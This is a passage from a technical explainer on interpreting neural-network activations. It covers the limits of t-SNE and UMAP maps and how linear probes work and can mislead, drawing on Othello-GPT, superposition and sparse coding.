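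The function $w$ is "heavy-tailed", meaning that it falls slowly as the distance grows. In thousands of dimensions, a point can have many others at a moderate distance that are also far from one another, but a plane has too little room for this arrangement. The heavy tail lets moderately dissimilar points spread out instead of piling up in the middle. A pair whose similarity is a hundredth of the maximum has to be 10 units apart with $w$, compared with 2.1 units with the Gaussian function $e^{-d^2}$.

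Finally, t-SNE moves the points to make the two sets of similarities agree. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE penalises separating neighbours much more than placing distant points together. If the map separates two neighbours, so that $p=0.01$ but $q=0.001$, the pair adds 0.023 to the sum. If it wrongly places two points together, so that $p=0.001$ but $q=0.01$, the pair subtracts 0.0023. t-SNE penalises this second mistake only because the $q$ values add up to 1, so too much similarity for one pair leaves less for the others.

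The minimisation works like a system of forces. The slope of the KL divergence at a point's position is

$$\frac{1}{4}\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i}=\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)-\sum_{j\neq i}q_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)$$

with $\alpha=1$. Moving against the slope pulls each point towards its neighbours (the first sum) and pushes it away from every other point (the second). Implementations begin with *early exaggeration*, in which they multiply the attraction by a large $\alpha$ so that neighbours gather quickly. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) gives the usual schedule as $\alpha=12$ for the first several hundred steps and $\alpha=1$ after that.

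Unlike PCA, t-SNE can produce different maps of the same data, because the forces can balance in many arrangements and the starting positions influence which one the algorithm reaches. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) argues that for data spread symmetrically around a centre, there are infinitely many such arrangements, including some with clusters that the data lack. The main theorem depends on two unproved conjectures, and a balanced arrangement may be too unstable for the algorithm to stop there. Haridas and Murray also observed that a map with a lower KL divergence can show the clusters less well, so a researcher can't simply run t-SNE many times and trust the map with the lowest divergence.

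UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. The researcher chooses the number of neighbours, which has a similar role to perplexity in t-SNE. Like t-SNE, UMAP balances attraction between neighbours against repulsion between points in general. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the important difference is UMAP's stronger attraction, which makes its clusters tighter, while details such as how it weights the links have little effect. In the Wikipedia maps, UMAP separated the large topics more cleanly, while t-SNE showed smaller ones more clearly, such as individual countries within a topic about countries.

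### Well-separated clusters appear as clusters

t-SNE has been proved to find clusters when they are distinct enough. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that early exaggeration draws the points of a well-separated cluster together on the map, but two clusters could still overlap. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that every cluster ends up visibly separate from the others if the clusters are far enough apart compared with their own spread. This covers, for example, data from a mixture of well-separated Gaussian clouds.

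Real data often fail this condition. Haridas and Murray cite experiments by Yang, Chen and Corander in which t-SNE did not reveal the clusters in real datasets, whatever the perplexity, although other methods could cluster the same data well. The absence of clusters on a map is therefore weak evidence that the activations have none.

The theorems also prove only that if the data has clusters, the map will show them, whereas a researcher looking at a map needs to infer from it what the data is like.

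### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Write $D_{ij}$ for the squared distance between two activations, and suppose that we add the same constant $C$ to all of them. Every exponential in the neighbour probability gains the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-(D_{ij}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(D_{ik}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}}=p_{j|i}$$

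If a point has only two others around it, at squared distances of 1 and 9, and $2\sigma_i^2=8$, their neighbour probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the squared distances are 101 and 109 instead, the probabilities are the same. The perplexity depends only on the probabilities, so it is also unchanged, and the algorithm finds the same width. Yet the far point is 3 times as distant as the near one in the first case and only about 1.04 times as distant in the second (10.44 against 10.05). The rest of the algorithm doesn't use the original distances, so t-SNE can't distinguish the two cases.

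We can always construct such data by giving each activation its own extra dimension, in which its value is $\sqrt{C/2}$ and every other activation's value is 0. By Pythagoras's theorem, this increases the squared distance between each pair by $C/2+C/2=C$.

Random noise in a high-dimensional space has nearly the same effect. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 in each of 4,096 columns adds about 100 to the squared distance between any two activations, give or take about 2. t-SNE can therefore show clusters that the noise would hide from a method based on ratios of distances, but the map doesn't show that the clusters are barely separated compared with the noise.

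### Cluster strength, stability and outliers

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, turned this invariance into general theorems. They measured cluster strength with the *silhouette score*. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

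and the dataset's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 when there is no separation. A point with $a=1$ and $b=3$ scores 0.67. With the distances of 10.05 and 10.44 from the example above, it scores 0.04.

Bergam and colleagues proved that if a dataset has a positive score, then for every smaller positive score there is another dataset with that score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. For any score between 0 and 1, there are even inputs whose best possible map looks perfect, with two clusters each collapsed to a point. They also built an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells by shrinking all the squared distances and then adding a constant. The two t-SNE maps were hard to tell apart, although the impostor's clusters were far weaker.

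The impostor preserves the order of the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbour, second-nearest neighbour and so on as before. The clusters on its map therefore reflect which points really are nearer to which, but the map exaggerates how much nearer they are.

Another theorem concerns stability. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, however different they look, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 points that were all the same distance apart. They changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and t-SNE produced strikingly different maps. The theorem depends on data in which all distances are nearly equal, which is often true of high-dimensional data.

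UMAP can fail to find structure in the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes an attempt to map these directions for two networks trained on gene activity. The directions were almost perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of 0.0007, so nearly every pair was the same distance apart. UMAP produced a shapeless cloud, and the researchers instead drew a graph of which features were active together.

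A single point can also ruin a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while a PCA plot hardly changed. In so many dimensions, the squared distance from a point to the mean is only about half the squared distance between two points, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and pulled everything towards it.

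They repeated the test on 2,225 BBC news articles, using vectors of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 "poison points", each a blend of articles from across the dataset, could halve the map's silhouette score for the five news topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers caused no comparable drop, because t-SNE absorbed them into the map.

This tolerance makes outliers hard to find. However far an activation is from the others, its neighbour probabilities still add up to 1, so its total similarity to the other points is at least $1/2n$. If it were too far away on the map, its similarities there would be too small, and the attraction would pull it back. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing its distance from the other points by the diameter of those points. They proved that this value cannot exceed about 3.3 in any t-SNE map of a large dataset.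 In practice, it was rarely above 0.2. In a set of 5,050 financial records, PCA kept most of the 50 fraudulent ones apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

The enormous activations that can dominate PC1 in language models would therefore be easy to overlook in a t-SNE map. If they resemble one another, they would form a cluster at an ordinary distance from the others.

UMAP failed in similar ways in their experiments. The blood cells and their impostor again gave similar maps, but the clusters changed position, so UMAP's invariance is not exact. UMAP was as unstable as t-SNE when all distances were nearly equal. A single poison point did less damage than in t-SNE, though several could still distort the clusters. UMAP also tended to place outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE left them at the edges. These findings are only experimental, and Verma notes in the lecture slides *tsne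 perils* that nobody has proved theoretical results of this kind for UMAP.

### Jumps and fragments in maps of an image network

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied what happens to one point as it moves gradually from one cluster to another. They froze a finished t-SNE map, added a new point to the data and computed its best position on the map. Freezing the map is reasonable if the extra point barely affects the others, which is true of an ordinary point but not of a poison point. When they tested this on several datasets, the map usually changed by about 3 to 7%.

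Their first test used 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds that were already two-dimensional, so t-SNE had no dimensions to discard. They moved the new point in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its best position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. Liu and colleagues proved that when a map has two distant clusters of equal size, the midpoint between them is unstable. The forces push a point towards one cluster or the other, and a tiny difference in similarity determines which. A clean gap can therefore appear between two clusters even if the data contain many points in between.

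At a low perplexity of 5, the same overlapping clouds broke into many small fragments that did not correspond to anything in the data. When only a few neighbours count, the new point can get stuck in any of many separate positions that are each better than their surroundings. A higher perplexity usually reduces the fragmentation, but one that is too high can merge real clusters.

They then turned to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They took its 512-number activation vectors for 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 photographs of textures, which belong to none of the categories. t-SNE put some of the textures inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars, whereas an accurate map would have kept them apart. In the original activation space, these textures resembled both CIFAR-10 images and other textures, but the map removed this ambiguity.

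Liu and colleagues propose two scores to detect such errors, neither of which needs labels. The *perturbation score* is meant to detect false certainty about clusters. It is the furthest that an activation's best map position moves when the activation is shifted by a fixed distance in either direction along any of the first three principal components. A high score means that the point is close to a jump. The *singularity score* is meant to detect false fragments. It is large when the KL divergence is nearly flat in some direction around a point's position, so that a tiny change in the activation can move the point a long way. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the perplexity until the largest singularity scores stop falling quickly.

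They tested whether the perturbation score could identify the misplaced textures in the three clusters. Its average AUROC was 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen texture scored higher than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two standard methods for detecting unfamiliar data reached 0.70 and 0.41. The score also correlated with the network's uncertainty about the category, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.64 in the three clusters. An AUROC of 0.75 is good enough to flag suspect parts of a map, but not to clean it automatically, because a quarter of the comparisons are wrong.

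### The dispute over neighbour maps

The fiercest debate about these maps is in single-cell genomics, where each point is a cell and each column is the activity of a gene. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, concluded that two-dimensional maps distort such data so badly that they are counterproductive even for exploration. On average, fewer than about 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data were also among its 30 nearest on the map. The maps also failed to reliably preserve the order of distances between cell types, with correlations of 0.4 or less between the map and the full data. Groups of cells that were equally far from one another in the full data ended up at very unequal distances on the map, with the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest growing by a factor of 4 to 200.

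Some distortion is unavoidable. Chari and Pachter cite a mathematical bound showing that keeping every distance among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. To illustrate the problem, they trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

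Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion because both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They instead checked how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map were of the same type. This was over 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for a plot of two principal components. They agreed that fewer than 40% of the true nearest neighbours remained nearest neighbours on any map, but the new neighbours usually came from nearby in the full data and were of the same type.

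The cell types in this test came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset with known cell types, and t-SNE and UMAP again separated them while the elephant and PCA did not. But Chari and Pachter point out that common software gives the same list of nearest neighbours to the clustering and mapping algorithms, so in everyday use a map in which the clusters look distinct is not independent evidence for them.

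Lause and colleagues found that clusters had much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the full data. They take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are a poor guide and may not be worth preserving. The work of Bergam and colleagues suggests that the maps may instead exaggerate the clusters, since t-SNE can raise the silhouette scores of weak clusters as easily as those of strong ones. Both interpretations can be true, because a map may remove noise that obscured a real grouping and also make that grouping look far sharper than it is.

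Critics and defenders disagree less about practical advice than their papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues agree that nobody should trust distances on a map or use its coordinates for further calculations, and they want researchers to confirm any finding in the original data. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, also calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration and objects to its use by people who do not understand how it works. They still disagree about whether a map helps someone who does not yet know what to look for. The defenders have the better case, because t-SNE and UMAP grouped cells by type far better than the alternatives, and a false lead does little harm if the researcher checks it. But the 90% figure requires labels, so a researcher exploring unlabelled activations can't compute it.

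### Safe and unsafe readings

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains typical examples of t-SNE maps from language-model research. The researchers gave the small model Pythia-160m questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and used sparse autoencoders to break its activations into features. They made t-SNE maps with one point per token and coloured the same points in turn by subject, question and part of speech. Tokens grouped by subject and question when mapped using the "high-level" features of the new autoencoder, and by part of speech when mapped using its "low-level" features. The model's original activations showed a mixture of both groupings.

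The safest conclusion from these maps is that tokens close together in the first one tend to come from the same question or subject. You can easily check this without the map by finding each token's nearest neighbours in the full feature space and counting how many share its label. The grouping is less surprising than it looks, because training encouraged the high-level features to stay similar from one token to the next, and adjacent tokens belong to the same question.

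Comparing the colourings is also reasonable, as long as the difference remains when the perplexity and the starting positions change. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows a similar rule for a UMAP of token sequences, using only large-scale patterns that depend on which points are close both on the map and in the original space. A researcher can check individual regions with the scores from Liu and colleagues, or with the software in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, which flags neighbourhoods that a map has split up.

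Other readings of the map need outside evidence. If the history questions lie next to the law questions and far from the physics questions, this may only reflect the points' starting positions. A large island may be no more varied than a small one, and an empty strip between two islands does not mean that no tokens lie between them in the original space. Clusters computed from the map's coordinates are also not reliable evidence about the model. de Bodt and colleagues clustered their Wikipedia map only to label the picture, and they warn against using those clusters in later analysis.

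The high-level features may also contain information about parts of speech, even though those colours are mixed together. Neighbours depend on total distance, so features with high variance largely determine which points are close to each other. In the four-sentence example, the nearest neighbour of each sentence is the one about the same city, which always has the opposite truth value. A neighbour map coloured by truth would therefore look mixed, even though truth has its own direction, *u*.

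## Linear probes: reading a named property from a layer

Unlike a neighbour map, a linear probe can separate the four sentences perfectly by truth, because its labels determine which differences between activations count. However, it tests only for the property that the researcher labelled, and the exact definition of that property can decide the result.

### Fitting and testing a probe

The researcher chooses a property, labels a set of inputs for it, runs the network on them and records the activation vector at one layer and token position. Most studies repeat this at every layer.

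A probe for a property of a whole text can use the last token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors. The research group EleutherAI compared these options on two small Gemma language models. Averages generally did better on one collection of datasets and last tokens on another, so neither is consistently better. A third option, the attention probe, learns how much weight to give each token. It is not strictly linear, because those weights depend on the activations.

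For a yes-or-no property, the usual probe is logistic regression. It computes $w\cdot x_i+b$ for each activation $x_i$ and converts the result into a probability $p_i=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x_i+b)})$. Fitting means choosing the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where the label $y_i$ is 1 or 0. Each example costs minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The last term is the ridge penalty. Without it, the weights would grow forever whenever a probe could separate the training examples perfectly, because larger weights would keep pushing the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. For a property with more than two values, the probe has one weight vector per value. Alain and Bengio point out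 that this fitting problem is convex, so unlike t-SNE it has no inferior solutions in which the algorithm could get stuck.

For a numerical property, such as a position in a line, the usual choice is ridge regression, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-w\cdot x_i-b\right)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

This has an exact solution. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $c$ is the average of the centred activations, each multiplied by its label, then $w=(C+\lambda I)^{-1}c$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For the four sentences, with labels of 1 for true and −1 for false, $c$ is (3, 4, 0), or 5*u*. The variance along *u* is 25, so

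$$w=\frac{5}{25+\lambda}\,u$$

With a tiny penalty, $w$ is about $0.2u$ and the predictions are almost 1 and −1. With λ = 25, the predictions shrink to 0.5 and −0.5 but keep the right signs. The penalty changes only the length of $w$ here because $u$ is a principal component. In general, it also changes the direction.

The researcher then tests the probe on examples it was not fitted to. EleutherAI used 80% of the examples for fitting and 20% for testing, and chose among four penalty strengths by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the fitting data. Separate test data are essential because a linear probe on *d* columns can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on up to *d* + 1 examples. In a residual stream with 4,096 columns, a perfect score on 4,000 training examples is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the property. A good score on new data still needs the further checks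 described in the next section.

### What the weight vector is

The weight vector is a list of *d* numbers, like an activation. Dividing it by its length gives a direction. The probe's output depends only on an activation's value along this direction, and the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a flat surface perpendicular to it.

The vector $w$ can differ from the direction along which the network stores the property. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes a feature's *representation vector*, which the feature adds to the activation, from its *probe vector*, which is used to read the feature from the activation. Suppose that a text about cats adds (1, 0) to an activation and a happy text adds (0.6, 0.8). Using (1, 0) as the probe for cats would give 0.6 for a happy text without any cats. The vector (1, −0.75) is a better probe because it gives 1 for cats and 0 for happiness,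 even though the network never adds this vector to an activation. A probe vector must be perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features, so it depends on them as well as on its own feature.

### Why researchers limit the probe

One reason to prefer linear probes is that they take weighted sums of the activations, which is also the first step in the next layer.

The other reason is that a stronger probe could compute the property itself instead of reading it from the layer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original and could be decrypted by a reader with unlimited computing power. If a probe decrypted the message, its success would not be evidence that the sender had written in plain language.

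Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew the opposite conclusion and recommended the strongest probe available. They took the purpose of probing to be measuring the mutual information between the label *T* and the activation *R*:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains given the activation. A probe's average loss can't be lower than $H(T\mid R)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information, which gets tighter as the probe improves.

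They then proved that this quantity does not measure anything about the network. A network computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is almost certain with real numbers, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore get the same score at every layer, and that score would be a property of the language.

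Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments showed that real probes are far from perfect. They trained deep probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model, and from fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations hold at least as much information as the word alone. But in six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was slightly lower, because the probes had too little data to extract everything. They concluded that researchers should study how easily a reader can extract information, and should define this rigorously.

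Xu and colleagues had proposed one that same year. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted readers and define the *usable information* as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can achieve from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest it can achieve without seeing $X$. If the family contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear regressions, it is $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that the regression explains, multiplied by that variance. Computation cannot create ordinary information, but it can create usable information, as decryption does.

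Using the strongest probe therefore makes sense if the aim is to measure the information in a layer. But most researchers want to know what a later layer could easily use, and restricting the probe to be linear is part of how they define "easily".

### What a rising score means

When a probe's score rises from one layer to the next, the property has become more accessible. For example, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell across the layers of the image network ResNet-50. The pixels already contained all the information about the image's category, and the layers rearranged it so that a weighted sum could pick it out.

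Probe accuracy can rise from one layer to the next even without training. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. The probe's error was 8% on the raw images and 2% after several layers with random weights.

In a transformer, a score may also rise because attention has brought in information from earlier token positions, without any change in its form.

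### A worked example: exclusive or

The four sentences are a small example of computation creating usable information. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the sentence is about Madrid and $x_2$ be 1 if the sentence is false. The sentence names Spain when exactly one of these bits is 1, so whether it names Spain is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the two.

| Sentence | $x_1$ (Madrid) | $x_2$ (false) | $x_1x_2$ | Names Spain |
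|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is in Spain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Madrid is in Spain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Madrid is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe can read either bit, along *v* or *u*, but not their XOR, because the France and Spain rows share a midpoint. The best logistic probe for the XOR gives every sentence a probability of 50%. Accuracy can be misleading here, since some linear classifiers classify three of the four sentences correctly.

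Now suppose that the next layer adds a neuron that computes $x_1x_2$. It could do this by taking the weighted sum $x_1+x_2-1$ and replacing negative results with 0, a standard operation called ReLU. A linear probe can then use the fact that

$$\mathrm{XOR}(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$$

With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the linear probe predicts the country correctly every time. The activations in both layers contain one bit of information about the country, but the amount a linear probe can use rises from zero to one bit between the layers.

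This jump shows that the layer computed something nonlinear, because weighted sums of $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone could not have made the XOR readable. But the jump is not enough to identify which nonlinear features the layer computed. The probe would also score perfectly if the layer had one neuron for "Madrid and not false" and another for "false and not Madrid", because adding their outputs gives the XOR.

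The layer need not even have learned anything about countries. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two numbers through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small network, and tested whether a linear probe could recover them. With random weights and about 100 neurons, $R^2$ was already close to 1, as high as in a network trained for the task. They then reversed the test, measuring how much of the variance in the activations the two numbers could explain linearly. In networks with 1,024 neurons, this was about 20% with random weights, 78% after ordinary training and 99% after training with a strong penalty on large weights. The probe's score was essentially perfect in all three cases, so it could not be used to tell whether a layer was organised around the two numbers or whether they were a small part of a much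 more complicated arrangement.

### Othello-GPT: black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known case where the wording of the property changed the result comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of moves, such as "E3", without the state of the board. It learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

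Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 tiles as black, white or empty, to test whether the network kept track of the board. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% when the network had random weights. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network, but hardly improved on a linear probe when the weights were random. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

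In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, first layer measured | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
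| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The linear probe scored 75% but had learned almost nothing about colour. About 53% of the tiles were empty, so a probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 76% of the time.

A disc is white when either it is "yours" or white is about to move, but not both. Colour is therefore the XOR of these two properties, which a linear probe cannot compute from them but a nonlinear probe can. The nonlinear probe did recover the colour, but the last step of the computation took place in the probe. If Li and colleagues had used only positions in which black was about to move, "black" and "mine" would have meant the same thing, and their linear probe would have worked.

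The new labels also suit the training task better, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". The network therefore needs only one version of the rules. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that draw information from earlier tokens, attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

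Attention alone can raise a probe's accuracy. In one of their measurements, a probe for whether a tile was empty had an accuracy of 76.8% before the first attention layer and 98.9% immediately after it. Each token names only one move, and attention had added information about the other moves.

Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that tile to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which used the nonlinear probe to adjust the activations step by step, did about as well, with an average of 0.12. The network therefore uses its record of the board, and the linear description of that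 record is simpler than the nonlinear one. The network may also have another way to predict legal moves, because late in the game the correct moves often emerged at an earlier layer than the complete board.

Later studies confirmed the linear result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same accuracies at each layer, and linear probes worked even on a single-layer version of the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to larger models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and presented more direct evidence that such models learn the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) described a two-step process in which the network updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves.

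A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a property or stores it in a complicated way, because the researcher may have probed for a combination of two properties that the network stores separately.

### Features that are stored linearly but not linearly readable

A linear probe can also fail even when the researcher has named the right feature and the network stores it along a direction. This can happen in superposition, when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes *linear representation*, where a feature is stored along a direction, from *linear accessibility*, where a linear probe can read it, and proves that the first does not guarantee the second.

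Suppose three features share a two-dimensional layer. Their strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ lie between 0 and 1, at most two are present at once, and their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). We want to know whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. In the training data, feature 2 occurs with feature 1 and with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. The first coordinate of the activation works perfectly as a probe on this data, because it equals $z_1$ when feature 3 is absent and is never positive when feature 1 is absent.

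For an input with $z_1=0.7$ and $z_3=0.6$, the activation is (0.34, −0.48), so the probe gives 0.34 and wrongly answers "no". No other linear probe can solve the problem in general, because a probe that ignores feature 2 must ignore the second column, and feature 3 always affects the first.

The feature values can still be recovered. The second column is negative, so feature 3 must be present. The first column is positive, so feature 1 must be present too. At most two features can be present, so the only solution is $z_3=0.48/0.8=0.6$ and $z_1=0.34+0.6\times0.6=0.7$. This method is nonlinear because it requires first working out which features are present.

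The number of dimensions needed to recover a layer's features depends on how many are present at once. Suppose a layer stores *m* features, of which at most *k* are present in any input. With a nonlinear method, about $k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that reading all of them linearly, for every possible combination, takes at least about $\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\ln(m/k)$. For a million features with 100 present, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts these at about 920 and 20,000 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in a typical residual stream. Both figures are rough because they leave out unknown constant factors.

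The larger figure also covers the worst possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a typical combination instead. If the feature directions are random and there is no other noise, all *m* readings are within ε of their true values, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, when

$$d\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

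This grows in proportion to *k* rather than to its square, but the constants still matter. For a million features with 100 present, an error of up to 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. That figure requires all million readings to be accurate at once. A researcher with one probe needs only one accurate reading, so *m* drops out of the formula and about 4,200 dimensions are enough. A model can therefore be too narrow for linear probes to read all of its features at once, even though a probe for any one of them usually works.

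Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well linear probes work on new combinations of features. They generated artificial activations by using a random matrix to mix features of known strength into fewer dimensions. As in the example above, the task was to tell whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. With 100 features, 10 present at a time, and 47 dimensions, the linear probe was right about 68% of the time on the new combinations.

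Their remedy is *sparse coding*, which estimates the strengths of the features before applying a probe. For each activation $x$, an algorithm searches for the list of strengths $h$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-Wh\rVert^2+\gamma\sum_j|h_j|$$

where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. The first term requires the features to add up to the activation, and the second, whose weight is γ, favours explanations with few features. The researcher then fits an ordinary linear probe to $h$ instead of $x$. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true directions, accuracy on new combinations was about 97%, even with 10,000 features.

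In a real network, nobody knows the true directions, so the algorithm must learn them by alternating between estimating $h$ and improving $W$. This raised accuracy from 68% to 88% in the test with 100 features. With 10,000 features, the learned directions were mostly wrong and the method did worse than the linear probe. Sparse autoencoders, which learn directions together with a fast formula for estimating the strengths, had no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly. Replacing their formula with the full search did not help either, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues identify learning the directions as the main unsolved problem.

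Sparse coding has so far improved only slightly on linear probes in real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. These tasks did not withhold any combinations of features, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does. The results therefore do not show how often linear probes on language models fail in this way, and they support abandoning probes less strongly than the paper's title suggests.

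## What a high probe score can come from

A linear probe can miss a property that a layer stores. It can also score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned, and each reason needs a different check.

| Possible source of a high score | Check |
|---|---|
| The probe has enough weights to fit any labels | Test it on new examples |
| The probe has memorised a label for each word | Give each word a random label and see whether the probe learns those too |
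| Random layers would make the property just as readable | Fit the same probe to an untrained network |
| The input words give the label away | Fit a probe to the words alone |
| The probe reads another property that usually accompanies the labelled one | Test it where the two properties come apart |
| The probe relies on a quirk of one dataset | Test it on another dataset |

### How many labellings a probe can fit

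A probe with thousands of weights can fit meaningless labels. Cover's function counting theorem gives a formula for how many labellings it can fit, and Orhan (2014) gives a short derivation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. In the formula, $C(p,N)$ is the number of ways to label $p$ points in $N$ dimensions "yes" or "no" so that a flat surface through the origin separates the two groups. The points must be in *general position*, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent, as is almost always true of random points.

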